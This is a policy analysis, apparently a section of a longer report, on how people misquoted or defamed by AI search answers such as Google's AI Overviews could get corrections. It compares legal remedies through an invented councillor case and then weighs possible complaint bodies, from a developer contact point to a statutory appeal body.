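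The councillor has a much stronger defamation claim than the newspaper. In England she has a year to sue, and must show that the overview seriously harmed her reputation or was likely to. A false report of a fraud charge just before an election should pass that test. Google could not prove that the accusation was true, but it could still dispute whether it is liable for an AI Overview. If she won, the court could award damages, forbid Google to repeat the claim and, under the Defamation Act 2013, order it to publish a summary of the judgment. The newspaper would have to prove serious financial loss, and £600 is unlikely to be enough. It could also sue for passing off, but such a small loss would hardly justify the cost.

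Using data protection law would cost the councillor less. The UK's law closely follows the GDPR, so she could ask Google to correct the false statement and to tell its recipients about the correction, and would normally get an answer within a month. If Google refused, she could complain to the Information Commissioner or go to court.

Under the EU's code of practice for AI models, only the newspaper could complain, as the copyright owner, and the code's copyright chapter does not cover a false statement about the councillor.

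| Procedure | Who may complain | What they must prove | Who decides | Time to a decision | Remedy | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's feedback button | Anyone with the answer on screen | Nothing | Google | No limit | Perhaps better answers later | None |
| Press regulator, if it had authority (IPSO's rules) | All three | Significant inaccuracy | Complaints Committee | Three to six months | Published correction or ruling | Review of the process only |
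| DSA notice, if it applied | All three | Illegality | Google | "Timely" | Removal | Court; outside dispute body only for online platforms |
| Report to the CMA | All three | That Google's methods are inadequate | CMA, if it investigates | No limit | Changes to Google's methods | Judicial review only |
| Claim under section 101 | Anyone who suffered loss or damage | Breach of the UK rule, and the resulting loss | High Court or Tribunal | Probably years | Damages or injunction | Higher court |
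| Defamation claim | Councillor; newspaper if its financial loss is serious | Serious harm to reputation | Court | Months to years | Damages, injunction, perhaps a published summary | Higher court |
| Data protection complaint | Councillor | Inaccurate personal data | Google, then the Information Commissioner | One month for Google | Correction or deletion, perhaps notice to readers | Courts |
| EU code | Newspaper | Breach of the copyright chapter | Google | "Reasonable time" | Compliance with the chapter | None in the code |

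### Where the gaps are

The voter has the least recourse. Pressing the button or writing to the CMA gives the voter no right to an answer, and the DSA notice probably doesn't apply. The voter also can't make Google tell other people who saw the overview that it was false. The newspaper has more options, but only lawsuits end in an independent ruling, and those would cost far more than it lost. The councillor is the only one of the three with an affordable procedure that leads to an outside decision.

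Google judges its own answer, at least at first, when a complaint comes through the feedback button, a DSA notice or the EU code. In practice, only a court or the Information Commissioner could make an independent decision on this one overview.

Anyone can prove the mistake in a few minutes by comparing the overview with the article. But most of the procedures depend on something else, such as whether the statement was illegal, whether Google's methods were reasonable or how much money the complainant lost. The newspaper and the councillor want a decision on whether the statement was wrong, and they would come closest to getting one from a press regulator or under data protection law.

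The usual remedies are removal and money, and the voter would not learn from either that the councillor was only a witness. A press regulator could order a correction if it had authority, and a court could order a published summary, though probably long after the election. The data protection duty to notify recipients fits the voter's situation best, but only the councillor could invoke it.

The three complainants would do better to act together. The voter has a screenshot of the overview, the newspaper can confirm what it published, and the councillor has the right to demand a correction. Her strongest first step would be a data protection request with the screenshot and the newspaper's confirmation attached. Even so, Google would have a month to reply, which would end after polling day.

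### If the error harms only the newspaper

Now suppose the overview says the newspaper has endorsed the councillor. The newspaper never endorses candidates, and her opponent's supporters accuse it of bias. The false claim does not harm the councillor and may even win her votes.

She would have no defamation claim, and the newspaper probably wouldn't either, because endorsing a candidate is a respectable thing for a newspaper to do. A DSA notice would fail for the same reason, even if the procedure applied, unless the newspaper could find another law that the statement broke. The newspaper might still have a claim for passing off if it could show that the false endorsement had damaged its business.

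Under data protection law, the councillor could ask Google to correct the statement even though it does her no harm, because a claim about who has endorsed her is information about her. The newspaper is harmed but could not make this request, because the law protects only individuals. The paper would have to persuade her to complain about a mistake that helps her campaign. If the overview had attributed the endorsement to the editor by name, the editor could make the request. A publisher's chance of getting a correction under this law may therefore depend on whether the assistant named one of its journalists.

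The UK rule fits this version better than the original, since the whole error is a false attribution. But the newspaper would still have to show that Google's methods were inadequate, and it could not solve the problem by withdrawing a page, because it never published an endorsement. The attribution duty would not cover the same false endorsement in Gemini or ChatGPT. A press regulator with authority over Google would be the newspaper's best option, because IPSO's code covers misleading attribution even when the statement harms nobody else.

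### If the newspaper has corrected its own mistake

In the last version, the newspaper's first report wrongly said that police had charged the councillor. The newspaper corrected the article the next morning, but a week later the overview still says that the newspaper has reported a charge.

The councillor now also has a complaint against the newspaper, though a prompt and prominent correction may settle it. Her case against Google changes less, because personal data must be accurate wherever it came from, and in English defamation law, someone who repeats an accusation generally can't escape liability by naming the person who made it first. The newspaper's case against Google becomes much weaker, because Google can say it attributed the original report accurately. A press regulator would have to decide how soon Google should have noticed the correction.

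A correction may not reach an assistant for several reasons. The simplest is that the assistant uses a copy of the page stored before the change. The newspaper can ask Google to refresh its copy, but it would have to approach other search providers separately. The newspaper also cannot edit copies on other websites. If a news portal has republished the first version, an assistant may retrieve that one and credit either the portal or the newspaper.

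The place and wording of the correction also matter. Readers may see a correction in a regular print column or on a separate web page, but an assistant that retrieves only the article will not. Adding a note to the article is safer, but such notes often repeat the false claim, as in "An earlier version of this article said that police had charged the councillor". An assistant that works from short extracts could pick up the accusation without the words that withdraw it. Rewriting the false sentence in the article and describing the error in neutral terms ("An earlier version misstated the councillor's role in the case") would reduce this risk, though human readers would learn less about the error.

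A correction on the web does not affect an answer that a model writes without searching the web. ChatGPT searched the web for 46% of queries, according to a 2025 figure cited by Lorente and Gardhouse. Many of the rest had nothing to do with news, but an older story about a councillor could easily come up in one of them. Lorente and Gardhouse also note that training blends sources so thoroughly that nobody can trace what a model has learned to a particular page. A developer that heard about the correction might therefore not know whether the model had learned the old version. Withdrawing the article would not remove the old version from the model, and would take the corrected one out of AI search.

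News agencies have long faced a similar problem, since hundreds of newspapers may already have their copy. When an agency finds a serious error, it sends subscribers a notice to correct or withdraw the story. Publishers could send developers the same kind of notice in a standard machine-readable form, giving the article's address, the old claim and the new one. The developer could then fetch the page again at once and check for copies of the old version. If developers agreed on a shared feed, a small newspaper would have to send only one notice. Developers could accept notices only from verified website owners, so that the subject of an accurate story could not "correct" it.

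EU law already links legal protection to keeping copies up to date, but only for companies that pass information on unchanged. Article 5 of the DSA, in the Council of the European Union's text, shields a company that temporarily stores information to transmit it more efficiently. To keep that protection, the company must follow widely recognised industry rules on updating the information and quickly remove its copy once it knows the original has gone. It must also not modify the information. An assistant that rewords the newspaper's story does not meet that condition, so the updating rule gives its developer no incentive to pick up the newspaper's correction.

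## Should AI developers owe a correction process?

In the invented example, the newspaper and the voter had no affordable way to get an independent decision on the false AI Overview, although anyone could have proved the error in minutes. That gap doesn't by itself mean that Google owes them a new procedure. The argument that it does rests on three premises:

1. Whoever puts false words under someone else's name is responsible for repairing the effect.
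2. Only the developer can see and change what its assistant tells people.
3. Feedback that never leads to a decision repairs nothing for the person who gave it.

If all three hold, developers owe complainants a process that ends in a decision and, when the complainant is right, a repair.

### Testing the premises

Most people would agree that a journalist who invents a quotation should correct it. A developer's obligation is less clear, because nobody at the company wrote or read the sentence. In *Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*, published in The Volokh Conspiracy in 2023, the law professor Eugene Volokh compares developers to bookshops, which don't write their books but can be liable under US law for selling a defamatory one once they know what it contains. Volokh argues that developers should be liable on at least the same terms,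 since they also built the program that produced the falsehood. The post's main example is a man about whom a chatbot produced damaging quotations, credited to publications that had never printed them. Once he complains, the company can do a simple search to confirm that the quotations don't exist, so if it lets the program keep repeating them, it does so knowingly.

Volokh's argument supports a narrower duty than the premise does. It concerns defamation, while many false credits harm nobody's reputation. Volokh would also require the developer only to block the statement in future, whereas repairing its effect would include telling people who had already read it. Volokh would not make a developer investigate when its program accurately reports a credible source and the subject disputes what the source said. That exception seems right, because a developer is clearly responsible for words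 its system invented or altered, but much less so for words it repeated faithfully or the user put into the question.

Readers can see their own answers, and publishers can correct or withdraw their own pages, but only the developer has the records and can change the system. An outside judge therefore depends on the company's cooperation, as the EU's experience with social media shows. Appeals Centre Europe, one of the dispute bodies certified under the Digital Services Act (DSA), had received more than 340 eligible disputes about YouTube by the end of August 2025. It had decided only 29, because YouTube had supplied none of the content, RTÉ reported. Someone complaining about an AI answer is better placed, because they can compare a screenshot with the published article, but the developer would still have to confirm that the screenshot was genuine and test whether a repair had worked. This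 is a good reason to make developers investigate complaints and share their records, but not to let them judge their own cases.

Feedback can help a publisher even when it doesn't lead to a decision, because a developer may fix an error after many users press the thumbs-down button. But the publisher can't rely on such a fix and wouldn't be told about it. A decision is also worthless if nobody carries it out. By the end of August 2025, TikTok had told Appeals Centre Europe in 20 cases whether it would implement a ruling against it, and had agreed to do so in half of them. A complainant therefore needs a decision, an attempt at a repair, and an account of what the developer did.

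With these limits, the argument supports a modest duty. When someone shows a developer that its assistant has falsely attributed words to a publisher, the developer should investigate, decide, make a reasonable attempt to fix the error and report back. The duty doesn't require every answer the assistant gives to be right.

### A duty to publishers and a duty to the public

The duty to publishers comes from the use of their names. An assistant that writes "according to CBC News" uses CBC's reputation to make a claim believable, and CBC may get the blame if the claim is false. Users who blame publishers for these errors also want regulators to step in, according to BBC research covered in *AI users blame news sites for chatbot errors, urge regulators to act* (Hersey, 2025). Because the duty comes from using the name, it applies even when the false claim harms nobody else, as with the invented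 election endorsement. Only publishers that the answer names or links to can invoke it, and they can usually prove their case from their own archives.

The duty to the public comes from people being misled, so it applies even if an answer names no source. Three Oxford researchers, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), defend it most fully in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* They use the term "careless speech" for confident, plausible text containing small inaccuracies, oversimplifications or misleading references. They argue that such text does more damage than obvious inventions, because experts and non-experts alike accept it and its effects on shared knowledge build up over time. They found few duties to tell the truth in EU law, mostly limited to particular sectors, professions or state institutions. They propose a new duty requiring developers to align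 their models with reliable evidence and draw on a plural and representative range of sources.

A complaints process could achieve only part of that, because people can't report errors they haven't noticed. Dropped qualifications and slightly distorted summaries would mostly go unreported, so the duty to the public also requires regular independent testing. Still, a reader who notices an error should be able to have it corrected for others, even if the publisher doesn't care.

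A developer can fulfill one duty but not the other, for example by deleting the publisher's name but leaving the false claim in place. Whoever handles the complaint should therefore check the attribution and the claim separately.

### Developers are not editors

Unlike an editor, a developer does not choose the text of an individual answer and cannot amend it, and the next answer may be different anyway. Developers can also argue that users should treat an answer as provisional. In *The First Stab Theory*, on The Volokh Conspiracy, Volokh considers this perhaps the best argument for protecting developers from libel claims. On this view, AI output is a "valuable first stab" at research, which the user then takes further.

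Few users say they click through to the links, which suggests that most don't check further. Volokh argues in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Large Libel Models* that a warning about possible errors doesn't protect a developer from liability. The Georgia court that ruled against Mark Walters gave OpenAI's warnings more weight. But whether or not a general warning helps the developer in court, readers can't tell from it which sentence is false.

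*AI, Free Speech, and Fitting LLMs Into Existing Law* (2025), an essay published by the James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank, describes choices about training data, fine-tuning and guardrails as "expressive speech decisions". A developer that used this argument to claim free speech rights in court would struggle to tell a misquoted newspaper that it had no part in the answer.

Because an AI assistant's answers have no fixed text to correct, Volokh suggests that the developer keep a table of statements it knows to be false and check each answer against the table before the user sees it. Such a filter would miss some rewordings and block some innocent mentions, but Volokh's standard requires only reasonable steps. Most people who could be misled will ask ordinary questions, and few will try to get around the filter. The proposal looks more feasible now than in 2023, because newer models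 are better at recognising the same claim in different words. OpenAI's block on Brian Hood's name was too broad, because a filter should target the false statement rather than every answer about the person.

### Free speech and attempts to bury accurate reporting

In the United States, a law requiring developers to correct errors would face a constitutional challenge. Volokh (2024) explains in *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability* that AI output probably enjoys much the same First Amendment protection as human writing, subject to the same exceptions, such as defamation. In a 2023 post, Volokh bases this protection mainly on the interests of readers, who can learn from an answer even if no human author is expressing anything in it. If Congress passed a law ordering OpenAI to publish a correction whenever ChatGPT credited Yahoo with a *USA Today* article, the courts might well strike it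 down, as the Supreme Court did with Florida's right-of-reply law for newspapers.

The objection is much weaker for defamatory statements. Volokh points to *Harte-Hanks v. Connaughton*, a 1989 Supreme Court case in which nobody at a newspaper listened to available tapes that supported the plaintiff's side. The court held that deliberately avoiding the truth in this way can make a newspaper liable, even to a public figure. US law therefore already gives a publisher a strong reason to investigate a specific warning that a damaging statement is false, and it could do the same for an AI developer. Joel Simon, who directs the Journalism Protection Initiative, argues that legal liability for AI is essential for informed democratic debate, but concedes that nobody can yet know whether it would produce better outcomes.

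European countries have more room to require corrections, but state involvement carries risks there too. Oxford University Press' *Fragmentation of press regulation* explains that in the UK dispute over recognising press regulators, critics feared interference by a future government, while supporters feared the influence of the newspapers that paid for the regulator. A body that judged AI answers would face both dangers. China's political controls on content show how badly a state-run body could turn out.

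The safest limit would be to let the body decide only whether an answer matches its source, not whether the source is true. That limit would also make the process harder to abuse than copyright takedown. If an answer reported an article correctly, a politician's complaint about it would fail, even if the politician disputed the article.

A developer might still block an accurate answer because defending it takes more effort. To discourage this, the process could require the developer to correct the wording where possible instead of removing the topic, and to publish how many answers it had blocked and why. None of this would stop a company determined to avoid controversy, but such a company can already block any answer without telling anyone.

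### Cost, self-interest and better models

Large companies can afford new duties more easily than small ones. Volokh describes this problem for lawsuits in *"Large Libel Models" Lawsuits, the Aggregate Costs of Liability*, published on The Volokh Conspiracy. A developer has to pay to defend against even weak claims and may be unable to buy insurance. The richest companies can cover their own losses, but these costs may keep start-ups out of the market. Volokh takes this concern seriously but notes that other industries bear similar liability, on the theory that innovators shouldn't make progress at the expense of the people they injure.

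A complaints process would cost much less than litigation. Volokh (2023) points out in *Large Libel Models?* that a libel suit over a model's design may require lay judges and juries to assess complicated technical claims about which designs are feasible. A complaints handler would only have to compare an answer with an article. Legislators could also exempt small developers, as the DSA exempts small platforms from its appeal rules, and a large developer could probably afford the staff needed to handle the volumes estimated earlier.

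Developers might also ask why they should owe more than the press does, since membership of IPSO is voluntary and critics call the regulator ineffective. This objection is fair when publishers want an outside judge for developers but refuse one for themselves, but it doesn't excuse developers from the basics. A newspaper outside IPSO can still have a complaints procedure and a place to print corrections, and its readers can see whether it has used them. The failings of press regulators mostly show what a new body should avoid, such as rejecting complaints without giving reasons.

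Publishers have money at stake as well as accuracy. Their joint principles for AI companies, as InPublishing listed them, begin with authorisation and fair value. A publisher negotiating a licence could send hundreds of complaints to put pressure on the developer. But the publisher's financial interest doesn't change whether a quotation appears in the article. The conflict of interest is a reason not to let publishers judge complaints alone, and to treat publishers the same whether or not they have a licence.

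The last objection is that better models will make the correction process unnecessary. Wachter and colleagues, writing in 2024, reject the idea that more and better data will eliminate false answers. They call language models "incidental truth tellers" because the models' true statements result from probability and human feedback, not from any commitment to truth. The February 2026 test on BBC news suggests that accuracy has improved a great deal since then. The theoretical point may still be right, but it is a poor basis for predicting how often models will be wrong.

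There is less evidence that attribution has improved as quickly, and even an excellent model can answer from an outdated copy of an article. Better models would also reduce complaints, and so the cost of handling them. Rapid improvement is therefore mainly an argument for a small process that developers can start soon. A large institution might take years to set up, and the errors it was meant to handle might have changed by then.

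### Meta's Oversight Board as a precedent

The Oversight Board, which Meta created and pays for, is the best-known attempt to make a technology company answer to an outside body. Its members, who include lawyers and academics, review Meta's decisions to remove or keep posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Meta has agreed to carry out the Board's decisions on individual posts. The Board can also recommend wider changes, which Meta may reject but must answer publicly within 60 days.

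According to the Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025), people sent the Board 558,227 appeals in 2024, the latest year with published figures, and Meta referred another eight cases. The Board issued 65 decisions, or about one for every 8,600 cases submitted. Of these, 32 were full, two were urgent, and 31 were "summary" decisions. The Oversight Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* explains that the Board issues a summary decision when Meta changes its mind after learning that the Board has selected the case. The prospect of a review was therefore enough to make Meta reverse itself in nearly half of the Board's decisions, but people whose cases weren't selected didn't have that help.

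The Board chooses cases that raise wider issues, so the low number is partly deliberate. Deciding so few cases would not work for correcting AI answers. The lower of the earlier UK estimates comes to about 25,000 complaints a year, and a body that decided 65 would reach one in 380. Dawn's *Facebook board admits frustrations in oversight work* (2025) quotes Jan Penfrat, of the campaign group European Digital Rights, as saying that effective oversight of Meta "would have to be a lot bigger and a lot faster". But complaints about misattribution should be quicker to decide than the Board's cases, because comparing an answer with an article takes much less judgement than deciding whether a post incites violence.

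The Board's recommendations may have done more than its rulings. Two Board members, Yoshino and Lemos (2026), report in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* that Meta has adopted roughly 75% of them in whole or in part, by the Board's own count. But according to the annual report, published information showed that by August 2025 Meta had fully implemented only 60 recommendations and partly implemented 47, together about a third of the 317 made. For most of the others counted as successes, Meta had either reported progress or said, without publishing proof, that it already did what the Board asked. Turner (2026), in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, reports that Meta had responded to 326 recommendations by the end of 2025, though responses can include refusals.

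The most thorough assessment of the Board is *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy*, by the legal scholar Evelyn Douek (2024). Douek credits the Board with real independence from Meta, with reforms that campaigners had sought for years, and with exposing some of the company's internal processes. But she finds that it often avoided the hardest questions, and that it tracked whether Meta had implemented its recommendations without establishing whether users were better off. An AI complaints body could make a similar mistake by counting closed complaints without testing whether the assistant still makes the false statement.

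Douek also points out that the Board's decisions have force only while Meta agrees that they do. Meta funds the Board through a trust and cannot take back what it has paid in, but the trust doesn't guarantee the next payment. In 2026 Meta added $13 million after considering whether to abandon the Board, Social Media Today wrote, citing Reuters. The previous top-up was $30 million. The new money should last through 2028, according to the Board's co-chair, Carozza, in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment to Oversight Board with Additional Funding*. The Board also could not stop Meta from ending its US fact-checking programme in January 2025. Three months later, the Board called the decision hasty and recommended that Meta study the replacement more closely.

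Meta's Oversight Board now wants a role in AI. In July 2026 it published tests of ten models and found them more reluctant to help users criticise governments that restrict speech. No other company had publicly shown interest in working with the Board by then, according to Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression* (2026). As of April, Meta had declined to let the Board formalise work with other companies, according to GigaLaw's *Meta's Oversight Board Considering Changes Based on AI*. In October the Board made its case to AI developers in an open letter, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026). Its experience is with free expression and content rules, so even a developer that accepted the offer would need separate staff to handle thousands of disputes about quotations and links.

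### Four possible designs

The table compares four ways to organise a correction process, from the simplest to the most independent. The details are suggestions, based partly on the bodies already described.

| Design | Who pays | Who may complain | What filters complaints | Objections it meets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published contact with a deadline | The developer | Publishers named or linked in the answer, subjects, and users who received it | A screenshot, the question, the date, and a mismatch between answer and source | Cost; free speech, if voluntary; better models |
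| Developer's ombudsman | The developer, through money it cannot withdraw | Anyone the contact has refused or not answered in time | An error that could materially mislead, or false words under a publisher's name | Developers are not editors; burying accurate reporting |
| Industry council | Developers, in proportion to use | The same people, and groups reporting a pattern | The same, with similar complaints grouped | Publishers' self-interest; state control; cost to small firms |
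| Statutory appeal body | Developers, by law, with small firms exempt | Anyone with a refused or unanswered complaint | The same, and the complainant must have gone to the developer first | Weaknesses of voluntary regulation |

A published contact with a deadline would be a small change from today's feedback forms. Somebody at the developer would have to read the complaint, compare the answer with the article and reply with reasons. Meta's handling of reports from its "Trusted Partners", a network of non-profits and researchers in 113 countries, suggests that a short deadline is realistic. Between the second quarters of 2022 and 2024, the share of these cases that Meta resolved within five days rose from 69% to 81%, although it was receiving four times as much content. A developer could start with a similar list of verified publishers and a five-day deadline. The developer would be judging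 itself, but it could partly make up for this by publishing how many complaints it had received, upheld and answered late.

Complainants could appeal to an ombudsman when the company said no. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Companies Have a News Problem* argues that AI companies should hire trained journalists and give them the power to make crucial decisions about news. An experienced journalist would suit the post, since most cases would depend on whether a summary was fair to an article. The ombudsman should be able to order a repair, which *The New York Times*' public editor never could.

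Yoshino and Lemos recommend protections for oversight bodies that would also suit an ombudsman, such as irrevocable funding, fixed terms, removal only for cause, and published reasons. The ombudsman could accept complaints that meet the BBC/EBU test of whether an issue could materially mislead the user. That test alone would admit too many complaints, because the broadcasters also applied it to missing context, where reasonable people disagree. The ombudsman could limit it to false facts, altered quotations and wrong attributions. A wrong attribution should qualify even if it misled nobody about the news itself, because the publisher's complaint is about the use of its name.

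An industry council could serve several developers, including those too small to pay for their own ombudsman. The Press Council of Ireland has seven independent members, including the chair, and six from the press. It appoints the Press Ombudsman and hears appeals from the ombudsman's decisions. An AI council could keep the seven independent members and divide the other six seats equally between publishers and developers, so that neither industry could outvote the public. An essay in Just Security proposes "user councils" as one of several checks on AI companies, and these councils could nominate some of the independent members.

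The Press Council of Ireland says independent regulation works best because it relies on editors' voluntary commitment to a code. That may be true where publishers have joined, but the UK's experience is less encouraging. An AI council would achieve little if Google and OpenAI stayed out. AI companies might join to avoid legislation, or because publishers made membership a condition of licensing their work.

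A statutory appeal body would settle membership by law. The experience of Appeals Centre Europe suggests that such a body could handle the number of cases. It reports receiving more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026, over half of them eligible. That total is close to the lower UK estimate for complaints about AI news answers, most of which would presumably never go to appeal. When the centre could see the disputed content, it disagreed with the platform 59% of the time. People probably appeal when they have a good case, but the figure still suggests that companies get many disputed decisions wrong when they judge themselves.

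In the vast majority of disputes about suspended accounts, platforms could not or would not supply the content, according to Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026). Platforms can also ignore the centre's rulings. A statute creating an AI appeal body would therefore need to give it the power to demand the developer's records and make binding decisions. Letting complainants win automatically whenever a developer withheld its records would also help anyone trying to suppress an accurate answer.

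A statutory body would be the most vulnerable of the four to a free speech challenge in the United States, and the hardest to adapt as assistants changed. In Europe and the UK, legislators could first require large developers to name a contact for complaints, respond by a deadline and publish figures. They could add the appeal body if independent checks of a sample of rejected complaints showed that developers were rejecting valid ones.
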